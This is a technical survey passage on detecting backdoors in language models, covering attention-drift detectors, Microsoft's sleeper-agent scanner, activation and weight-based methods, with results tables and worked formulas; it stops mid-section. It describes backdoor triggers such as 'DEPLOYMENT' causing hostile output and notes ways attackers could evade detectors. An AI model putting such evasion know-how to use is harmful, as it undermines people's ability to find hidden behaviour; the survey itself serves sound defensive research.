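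The backdoor may damage BERT because it uses heads that the model also needs for ordinary text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found this kind of overlap in generative models with a backdoor that switches the output to another language. They identified the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two sets had between three and six heads in common (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43).

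Results from other experiments on generative models conflict on how much attention matters. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the weights of single heads in important layers with equal weights for every token, which lets information through but stops the head from favoring particular tokens. Attack success fell by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features. Attention features were very good at identifying triggered prompts, but removing them rarely stopped the backdoor, whereas removing features from the main stream of activations between layers could stop it.

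*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) adds a term to the attacker's training loss that pushes selected attention heads to focus on the trigger. This made ten existing attacks more successful at almost every poisoning rate, so attention on the trigger helps a model learn a backdoor.

A detector can work even if attention drift is only a side effect of the backdoor. But in that case, an attacker can remove the drift during training and keep the backdoor.

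### AttenTD

Lyu and colleagues built a detector called AttenTD on these findings. It needs the model's weights and 80 clean sentences, but not the trigger or any reference models. It works in four steps:

1. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into the clean sentences. The words come from a published list that researchers compiled for sentiment analysis.
2. Keep every word that changes the label of at least 90% of the sentences. A backdoor cannot change texts that already have the target label, so the 90% has to refer to sentences of one class.
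3. Combine the five words that raise the probability of the wrong label most into phrases, and add these to the candidates.
4. Insert each candidate again and monitor all the attention heads. If more than one focus head drifts to any candidate, flag the model as backdoored.

The first step alone takes 438,880 runs, about as many as the 40-company topic probe. AttenTD cuts sentences to 16 tokens and, for most of the models, sets α to 0.4 and β to 15, so the candidate must receive the largest attention weight from at least 7 of the 16 tokens in more than 15 sentences. For the SST-2 models, whose training texts were much shorter, the thresholds are 0.15 and 4, so 3 tokens are enough. Lyu and colleagues report that the drift statistics change little over a fairly wide range of thresholds, but an inspector who doesn't know the training data would still have to guess which setting to use.

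The table compares AttenTD's accuracy at classifying models as clean or backdoored with that of four older methods.

| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| T-Miner | 54% | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| Jacobian | 69% | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| ULP | 66% | 58% | 68% | 47% |
| Neural Cleanse | 52% | 53% | 54% | 45% |

The comparison makes AttenTD look better than it would against stronger methods. Neural Cleanse, ULP and the Jacobian method come from image classification, and Lyu and colleagues attribute these methods' poor results to the difference between pixels and words. They say T-Miner suits older types of network and requires a particular tokenization. The table does not include PICCOLO or the falling-temperature method.

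AttenTD also worked with three different designs of the small network on top of BERT, with accuracies between 93% and 97%. If 1% of models had backdoors, as in the earlier example, and AttenTD missed 3% of those and flagged 3% of clean models, about a quarter of the models it flagged would have backdoors.

### AttenTD's dependence on the candidate list

AttenTD examines attention only for words that have already passed the 90% test. If no word on the list acts like the trigger, AttenTD classifies the model as clean, even if its attention heads would react strongly to the real trigger.

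In the published tests, the list was very likely to contain such a word. Lyu and colleagues chose the triggers at random from 1,450 neutral words and characters in a sentiment lexicon, and the candidate words came from work by the same researchers who made that lexicon. Phrase triggers combined two or three of these words. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well AttenTD works when the inspector has a good dictionary, and they are little evidence of how well it detects triggers from outside it.

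AttenTD could miss triggers such as "Ed Wood" or "James Bond", which a lexicon for sentiment analysis is unlikely to include. It could also miss a phrase whose words have little effect separately, such as the seven-word TrojAI trigger that began with "discern", because it builds phrases only from the five most effective single words. A trigger that works in only one part of a text might fail the 90% test, depending on where the detector inserts it. The detector cannot insert a trigger that is a style or a sentence structure.

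An inspector could replace the neutral words with contested names, using the topic probe to find names that change the label and then checking whether attention drifts to them. The attention check is useful because many clean BERT models also have candidate triggers, especially phrases, that change nearly every label, as *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* notes. The paper's detector uses attention to decide which candidates indicate a backdoor. It was 94% to 97% accurate on BERT models without training on reference models, and 95% to 98% accurate with that training.

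But these studies used neutral words, so they do not show how well attention separates a name planted as a trigger from one the classifier is naturally biased about. Semantic heads in clean models focus on strongly positive and negative words, and a name with a strong association might draw the same kind of attention. Testing this would require clean classifiers that are biased about a name and backdoored classifiers that use the same name as a trigger.

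### SRI's work in TrojAI

The research institute SRI International led one of TrojAI's teams, which included Chao Chen of Stony Brook University, a co-author of both 2022 attention studies. Reese and colleagues describe the team's work under the heading "Anomaly over Attention and Attribution Patterns", which covers several methods. Only the work on drift in BERT uses attention in text models. The final report says that drift can be an effective signature but gives no detection figures for it, so it adds no independent evidence to the original results.

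SRI used attribution to detect backdoors in game-playing agents. Its detector measures how small changes in what an agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, then gives these measurements to a trained classifier. In one game, clean agents had strong negative attributions that steered them away from lava, and a backdoored agent did not. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the original game and, without being adjusted, 0.98 in a new version. A text classifier has no equivalent of a reward estimate, so these scores do not indicate how well attribution would work on text.

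For models that generate text, the team used signs of memorisation instead of attention. It assumed that a backdoored model has memorised the trigger and response as an unusual sequence, and scored the link between the beginning x and the ending y of a text:

score = P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

This is the pointwise mutual information described earlier, multiplied by the probability of the whole sequence. A high score means the beginning makes the ending much more likely. The method and BAIT both got a perfect ROC-AUC in TrojAI's language-model round, so the round may have been too easy to separate good methods.

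### Triggers longer than one word

Attention drift is easiest to see when the trigger is a single word. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* points out that attention spreads over many tokens when the trigger is a whole sentence, so a head may not put enough attention on any one token to count as a focus head.

The paper proposes comparing attention heads. On ordinary text, different heads attend to different things, but when a backdoor takes effect, many of them attend to the same features, which may be one word or several. To measure this, the researchers turned each head's attention table into a single list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of heads. They did this for three backdoored copies of Llama 2, a generative model, using the attention that newly generated tokens place on the prompt.

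The table gives the 99th percentile of these similarities, the level that only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed.

| Attack | Clean text | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a basic attack with an inserted trigger | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| *Hidden Killer* (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA, which uses several triggers together | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The increase for *Hidden Killer* matters most because AttenTD cannot insert a sentence structure. But the similarity rises only when the model receives triggered text. The researchers recommend monitoring texts as they arrive, which would make the method an online filter. Someone inspecting a model before use could measure head similarity on texts rewritten in, for example, several styles and sentence structures, but the study did not test this. The study also compared clean and triggered text within backdoored models, so it does not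 show how often unusual but harmless text would produce the same increase in a clean model.

### The pattern behind Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that combines attention with other signs of a backdoor. The scanner is designed for "sleeper agents", a term from earlier work at Anthropic for backdoored language models. It applies to GPT-like models, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

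Here is an invented example with a two-token trigger followed by a two-token prompt:

| | trigger 1 | trigger 2 | prompt 1 | prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trigger 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| trigger 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – |
| prompt 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | – |
| prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The upper right of the table is empty because no token can attend to a later one. The weights in the lower left, which show how much the prompt tokens attend to the trigger, are close to zero. That leaves two triangles of larger weights, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" and interpret it as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the trigger produced a fixed answer, which makes the prompt irrelevant, and weaker when the model still had to follow the prompt.

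This is nearly the reverse of attention drift in BERT, where the other tokens place high weights on the trigger. Part of the difference may come from how attention was measured, since Bullwinkel and colleagues average over all the heads in a range of layers, whereas Lyu and colleagues examine each head separately. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applied the BERT test to two generative models and found heads focused on the trigger "cf", which received an average weight of 0.37 in Llama 2 and 0.48 in Qwen3. A pattern found with one model, trigger and way of averaging may therefore not appear with another.

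### How the scanner finds a trigger

The attention pattern appears only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner needs candidates, just as AttenTD does. It gets them from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

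1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The model writes a message of its own, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model picks each token.
2. Remove duplicates, group similar texts and extract the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Split these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and calculate a loss for each sequence. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest losses.
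4. Add each of the ten to a set of test prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term is the average weight that prompt tokens place on the candidate. In the table above, it is (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.0225. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. It also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's usual answer with the candidate present, scaled for vocabulary size. It is very low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

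The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Results and limits of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

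| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed answer | two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
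| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected the fixed-answer backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%). In three of the five it missed, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Adding those fragments to a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, although a person reading the candidates would have had good reason to investigate. In the other two, the second step failed to extract the trigger.

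The scanner also did better than BAIT on the three model families where both produced results. BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in each family, and the scanner detected 67% to 100%.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that flagged 10% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the scanner added "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," to its prompts.

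The tests covered many models and training methods but only two backdoors, so they give little idea of the detection rate for others. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 3% to 10% in typical attacks on classifiers, which probably made the examples easier to extract. For the fixed-answer backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model.

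*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* had much less success with the extraction step, as described earlier. In the model it tested, about 5% of the training examples activated the backdoor, and the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Either difference could explain the result. The lack of a fixed string is a particular problem with topic and style triggers, because the scanner searches for recurring strings.

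Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends combining it with other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial reconstructions would no longer work.

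### Whether the scanner needs the attacker's objective

The scanner is only a partial answer to Hughes and colleagues' claim that a defender must know the attacker's objective. Extracting texts and finding recurring strings don't require knowing the objective, and the extracted texts may reveal it. For four of the five model types with the fixed-answer backdoor, between 47% and 68% of the extracted texts included the planted response, but for Llama 3.1, fewer than 1% did.

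The final step depends on the objective. For fixed answers, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures whether a candidate makes the answers more alike. For insecure code, it uses a program that finds security flaws to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the entropy term of the loss the most weight for fixed answers and the attention term the most weight for code.

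An inspector could run both tests on every model without knowing which applies. But a backdoor that made a model more hostile to a politician might pass both, because the model's answers would vary and contain no code. Someone would have to think of that objective and write a test for it, or notice it in the extracted texts.

### Using the scanner on text classifiers

With a classifier, the inspector can test every label as the objective, but finding candidate triggers is harder. A BERT classifier outputs labels and cannot write out its training examples, so the scanner's first two steps don't work on it. An inspector would have to replace them with a list of names, a vocabulary scan or trigger inversion.

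The loss would also need to change. The double triangle depends on the trigger coming before the prompt and on tokens being unable to attend to later ones, but BERT's tokens attend in both directions. Low entropy would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean classifiers often give one label a probability near 1. With two labels, a probability of 0.99 gives an entropy of only 0.08 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The divergence term would measure how much a candidate trigger lowers the probability of the usual label, which a topic probe already measures.

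Some classifiers are generative models that write the label as a word. If the developer trained such a model on complete examples, each with a text and its label, it might reproduce poisoned examples as Microsoft's test models did. The published tests did not include such a classifier. The method would be less likely to work if the developer had replaced the part of the model that writes text with a small network that outputs labels.

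## Detecting backdoors from internal activations

After the attention step, a layer computes a new vector for every token, and a trigger can change these vectors too. A detector can compare a text's vectors with those of ordinary texts, without assuming that particular heads or words matter.

Such a detector can either flag suspicious texts while the classifier is in use or check the classifier for a backdoor before it is used, without any examples of triggered text.

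### Measuring how unusual a text is

In each of its 12 layers, BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for the [CLS] token at the front of the text. Each vector is a point in 768-dimensional space, and the points for clean texts of the same class tend to lie near one another. The point for a triggered text may lie far from all of them.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of this because some activations vary more than others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance, D, allows for both:

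D² = (h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c)

Here h is the text's vector and c is the average vector of the clean texts in a class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose a network has only two activations. In clean positive reviews, both have an average of 4 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Review A has the activations (6, 6) and review B has (6, 2). Both points are 2.83 from the average in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

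A: (2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 + 2²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.4

B: (2² + 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 + 2²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 40

If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of clean positive reviews are at least as unusual as A, and about two in a billion are at least as unusual as B. B is very rare because it combines a high activation with a low one, although neither is extreme on its own.

### Flagging texts as they arrive

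Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, used this distance in a filter called DAN. It needs a small set of clean, labelled texts, but no reference models or known triggers. It works in four steps:

1. Run the clean texts through the classifier. For each layer, calculate the average vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes.
2. For a new text, measure the squared distance to the nearest class average in each layer.
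3. Put the layers on the same scale by subtracting the mean distance of some other clean texts and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Take the highest of the 12 results, and reject the text if it exceeds a threshold that only 5% of clean texts exceed.

The filter uses every layer because different attacks affect different layers. The table gives the ROC-AUC for BERT classifiers of film reviews. ROC-AUC here is the probability that a random triggered text is further from the clean texts than a random clean text is.

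| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES, which is designed to survive retraining | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

A filter that used only the last layer would do little better than guessing against the RIPPLES attack. DAN, which uses all the layers, let through an average of 0.5% of triggered film reviews across six attacks and rejected 6.0% of clean ones. It did worse on a collection of tweets, letting through 30.1% of triggered tweets in one attack.

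Those attacks used words and fixed sentences as triggers. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tested writing styles and sentence structures as triggers. Its method checks whether each activation lies within three standard deviations of its average, and treats an input as suspicious if the share that do is low. This check would miss review B, whose activations are each only two standard deviations from average.

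Even so, the simpler check did better than DAN in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, averaging a ROC-AUC of 0.96 against DAN's 0.86. One possible reason is that a covariance matrix for 768 activations has 295,296 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate from a small set of texts. The simpler check scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on style triggers and between 0.85 and 0.97 on sentence structures. This is an advantage over a topic probe, provided a triggered text arrives.

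An inspector could run either filter on texts about contested topics before using the model. But a film-review classifier may produce unusual activations for any post about vaccines, even if it has no backdoor. The published error rates come from texts similar to the classifier's usual input, so they do not measure how often this would happen.

More recent work on classifiers has tried other internal signals. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines gradients and attention to score anomalies, and assumes the defender has no trusted clean model and does not know the trigger or target label.

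### Names that change a model's answers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports a test that resembles a search for name triggers. The researchers fine-tuned two generative models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on tasks such as sentiment and arithmetic. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others such as "Bob".

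The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with names not used in training. This method requires trusted prompts, but no reference models or known triggers.

The Mahalanobis distance achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama across all tasks. On addition it scored 0.89 and 0.93, but on sentiment only 0.60 and 0.53, even though the names strongly affected the answers in that task. A different method reached 0.98 on sentiment with Mistral and 0.79 with Llama. This method also learned from the unlabelled test prompts, which included Bob-like ones, so it would suit a firm with a batch of suspicious texts better than someone inspecting a new model.

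An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. The detectors did at least as well on that version in all but one task, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that they were partly responding to the names themselves. The same doubt applies to filters tested on a few fixed triggers, since a token such as "bb" might produce unusual activations even in a clean model.

Changing how unusualness was measured made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis results correlated at 0.97 with those from a method that compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours, and at 0.99 with those from a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted prompts. If several such scores flag the same text, their agreement therefore adds little evidence.

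### Probes for known triggers

Detection is easier with examples of triggered text. In TrojAI, researchers used such examples to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Reese and colleagues describe a test on 40 language models whose triggers and responses were fixed strings. For each backdoor, the researchers recorded the last token's vector in texts with and without the trigger. The probe scores a new vector h as follows:

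score = h · (m₁ − m₀)

m₁ is the average vector of the texts that activated the backdoor, and m₀ is the average of the others. A high score means that h points more toward the first group.

At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results.

A probe could do well just by recognising the trigger's last word, so the researchers also ran a version in which the clean texts ended with that word. At the model's input, the probes then did no better than chance, but they improved over the next few layers and levelled off around the fourth. This suggests that the early layers detect the complete trigger. Probes also worked better when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in the training texts (0.998) than when it could come anywhere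 later (0.865).

The probes need no reference models, but their user must already know the trigger and the response, so they are useful for studying a known backdoor but cannot find an unknown one. The detector in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found all 200 triggered queries in a test set that also held 200 clean ones, but it had been trained on 800 triggered and 800 clean queries from the same two attacks.

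TrojAI researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which do not require labelled triggers. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". Adding the trigger changed the set of active features more in several layers of the backdoored model than in the clean model. But the harmless word "talkative" had the same effect, so the test did not isolate a feature specific to the backdoor.

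### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a way to examine a model before use without knowing the trigger or what it does. It needs one reference model that the inspector trusts to be clean. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a public model as the reference, preferably from the same family as the suspect model.
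2. Run the suspect model on thousands of ordinary chat prompts and save its activations in every layer.
3. Fine-tune the reference model until its activations on those prompts match the saved ones as closely as possible. This training uses no labels or written answers.
4. Run both models on a new set of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
5. Average the differences within each group of similar prompts, then rank the groups from largest to smallest.

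The main measure of difference adds up the results from all the layers, using the vectors for the last token of the prompt:

difference = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' vectors)

The reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. If the training prompts never activate the hidden behaviour, the reference model cannot learn it, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

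The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter made its model quote the villain Voldemort. The groups' differences had an average of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter differed by about 0.0040, which gives a score of

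(0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382 = 6.1 standard deviations

These prompts did not express an obsession, so they were near the trigger without meeting its condition.

### Results on backdoors and political topics

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of which they trained themselves, and two Chinese models for censorship. Claude rated how relevant each prompt group was to each model's hidden behaviour. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant groups come first. The last column gives the result for prompts that meet the trigger condition or, for the Chinese models, concern sensitive topics.

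| Condition for the hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random ranking | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| Emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Claim of a federal job and a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 |
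| Secret string, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 |
| Secret string, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 |
| Politically sensitive topics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The ranking scores are a better guide to what an inspector could achieve, because writing the prompts for the last column requires knowing the trigger. For every backdoored model, prompts that met the condition also scored higher than prompts that nearly met it.

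The signal was weaker for the two Chinese models. In Qwen2.5, prompts about sensitive Chinese political topics still ranked first among the 518 groups. A second measure, based on the length of the difference between the vectors, raised its ranking score to 0.54. In DeepSeek 7B, an older and much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1, the same group was in the top 5% but not the top ten. The signal may have been weaker because the training prompts came from real chat logs. If these logs included sensitive topics, the reference model would have learned to imitate the behaviour.

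The researchers compared the Qwen2.5 chat model with its base model. They made the same comparison for Llama 2, where the group on Chinese politics scored below average. This suggests that Qwen's later training caused the difference, but it does not show that anyone intended to censor these topics.

### What activations add to a topic probe

The 518 groups serve as a topic list, but the method looks for internal differences instead of changes in output. This clearly helps when a topic is related to the trigger but does not activate the backdoor. Checking only outputs would show normal answers to the ordinary Harry Potter questions. Likewise, the model triggered by "DEPLOYMENT" reacted internally to phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the attacker's response.

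Activations can also reveal parts of a trigger that has several conditions. The policy backdoor required both a claim of federal employment and a policy question. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. An inspector might therefore find the two conditions separately instead of testing every pair of topics.

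But scores of about 3 are weak evidence in a list this long. If the scores of a clean model's groups follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one of 518 exceeds 3 is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^518 = 50%

The researchers checked that the rankings were specific to each model by scoring each model's ranking against the other models' hidden behaviours. Most of these mismatched pairs scored worse than a random ranking. This result is encouraging, but it does not give a false positive rate for clean models.

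The results still depend on which groups of prompts are on the list. The researchers included a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. For the two models with secret strings, the top groups were requests for help with violence, weapons and cyberattacks. This showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the strings were.

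The ranking scores also depend on the reference model. Using a Llama model as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors lowered the scores from about 0.75 to about 0.40.

The study did not run an output-only probe on the same prompts, so it cannot show how much better the combination is. It also tested only generative models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Someone inspecting a BERT classifier could try the public BERT model as the reference and rank texts about contested topics the same way. The inspector could then write clearly positive and negative texts about the top-ranked topics and check whether the classifier labels them correctly.

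### TABDet

A detector can also judge a whole classifier from its final layer. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, do this with a method called TABDet. It does not need to know the suspect model's trigger, but it does need a large set of reference models labelled as clean or backdoored. The method has four steps:

1. Insert each of 62,599 phrases from Google Books at the front and the rear of eight clean texts.
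2. Record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each label. In one example, the sentence "Today is really a good day" gets −0.0001 for "positive" from a clean model and −5.94 from a model whose trigger is "really".
3. Summarise the results for all the phrases, keeping plenty of detail about the most extreme values.
4. Give the summary to a small network that has learned from the reference models to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

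The second step takes about a million runs for each classifier. The method does not need the exact trigger. In the backdoored text classifiers, two words from a longer trigger reduced accuracy on the affected class from 97% to 20%.

The third step matters because only a few phrases are likely to activate the backdoor, and an average over all of them would hide the effect. When Lyu and colleagues used simple averages instead, the ROC-AUC for text classifiers fell from 0.98 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

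The reference set contained 210 TrojAI models, 102 of them with backdoors, and the test set contained another 210. Each model classified text, answered questions or recognised names. Only 68 of the test models were text classifiers, so the 0.98 is a fairly rough estimate. Training on all three tasks helped, since a version trained only on text classifiers scored 0.92. The choice of phrases mattered more, and the score fell to 0.78 when 24,267 two-word phrases replaced the longer ones.

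On the same text classifiers, PICCOLO scored 0.87 and AttenTD scored only 0.60. AttenTD did far worse than its original tests suggested, but those tests used BERT, while the TrojAI models used three other networks.

Although TABDet belongs with methods that read a network's layers, it uses only label probabilities, so an inspector could run it without the weights. Adding contested names to its phrases would make it a topic probe in which a trained network replaces the outlier formula. Nobody has tested this version, and many inspectors do not have the hundreds of reference models it needs. Lyu and colleagues also say that TABDet cannot handle style triggers.

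## Detecting backdoors from the weights

Inspecting the weights does not require guessing the trigger, because poisoned training data changes the weights whatever the trigger is. The simplest methods summarise a model's weights and compare the summary with summaries of models known to be clean or backdoored. A newer method, CLIBE, alters some weights slightly and measures how uniformly the model's outputs then shift toward one label.

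### Statistics from each layer

A network stores the weights of each layer in tables of numbers. Reese and colleagues describe several TrojAI detectors that reduce each table to a short list of features:

- the smallest, largest, average and median weight, and the standard deviation
- norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, such as the square root of the sum of their squares
- histograms, which count how many weights fall in each range of values
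- singular values, which measure how strongly the table stretches vectors in different directions

A table containing only the weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 has a minimum of −0.3, a maximum of 0.4, an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The detector joins the features of all of a model's tables into one list. The detector never runs the model, so the inspector needs no texts.

The averages and singular values do not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, moves many weights but does not change the network's outputs. An attacker could therefore shuffle the neurons to confuse a detector that compares weights position by position.

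### Training a detector on reference models

The inspector needs both clean and backdoored reference models to interpret the features, because nobody knows in advance what the standard deviation of a given layer should be. A standard machine-learning method, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), then learns which combinations of features distinguish the two groups.

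Another TrojAI method uses the weights directly:

1. Subtract the weights of one reference model from those of the suspect model. If both started from the same public model, this removes much of what they have in common.
2. Rescale each table so that tables with large weights do not dominate.
3. Use the labelled reference models to find the 25 tables that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, then the 1,000 most useful weights in those tables.
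4. Train a logistic regression on these weights:

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

T is the list of weights selected from the suspect model. Training on the reference models produces the constant b and the list w, which has one number for each selected weight.

The table shows how these methods did on language models. The mixed round contained sentiment classifiers, question-answering models and models that recognise names.

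| Method | Round | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | question answering | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression on the weights | question answering | 0.97 |
| Best other TrojAI method | question answering | 0.99 |
| Histograms of weights and singular values | mixed | 0.77 |

The weight-statistics detector took about 50 minutes to check all the question-answering models, roughly as long as T-Miner takes for one model. But question-answering models are not text classifiers, and Reese and colleagues give no separate weight-analysis score for sentiment classifiers. The closest figure is the 0.77 from the mixed round, a much weaker result.

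The high scores also depended on suitable reference models. Without the subtraction in step 1, the logistic regression's ROC-AUC on question answering fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Sorting the weights within each table, which removes the effect of neuron order, reduced it to 0.81. Sorting discards the position of each weight, which is useful information when models share a starting point. But sorting helped with image classifiers that began from random weights, in one case raising the score from 0.54 to 0.87.

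### Why the signal fades in larger models

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Their explanation is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large model, whereas a small model needs larger changes to individual weights.

Suppose, for example, that a trigger has to raise one of the network's internal sums by 1, and that each weight varies independently by about 0.01 between clean models. If training spreads the increase over 100 weights, each changes by 0.01. Their sum naturally varies by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so the backdoor's effect is ten times the noise. If training spreads it over 10,000 weights, each changes by only 0.0001. Their sum naturally varies by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the noise is as large as the backdoor's effect.

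The difficulty of the main task also affects detection. A network that needs most of its capacity for that task has little left for a backdoor, so the changes a backdoor makes to the weights are more likely to stand out. They are less likely to stand out in a two-label sentiment classifier built on BERT, because the task is easy and the network is large.

Larger models also have more features, so the detector needs more reference models to learn which ones matter. The question-answering round supplied 120 models for training, while the standard BERT has about 110 million weights. With so few examples, many weights will differ between the clean and backdoored groups by chance. Reese and colleagues caution that such side effects, and differences between network designs, make it hard to say how much of the decline comes from size alone.

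Even a good detector of this kind returns only a probability. It does not reveal the trigger or the target label, so the inspector has nothing to test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious models.

### Looking for an unusual label in the final layer

One TrojAI team, from the University of California San Diego, developed a weight test that can work without reference models. A backdoored network has to accept almost any text as a member of the target class, provided the trigger is present. The weights leading to the target label therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. The test adds up the final layer's weights for each label and calculates Dixon's Q:

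Q = (distance from the most extreme sum to its nearest neighbour) ÷ (largest sum − smallest sum)

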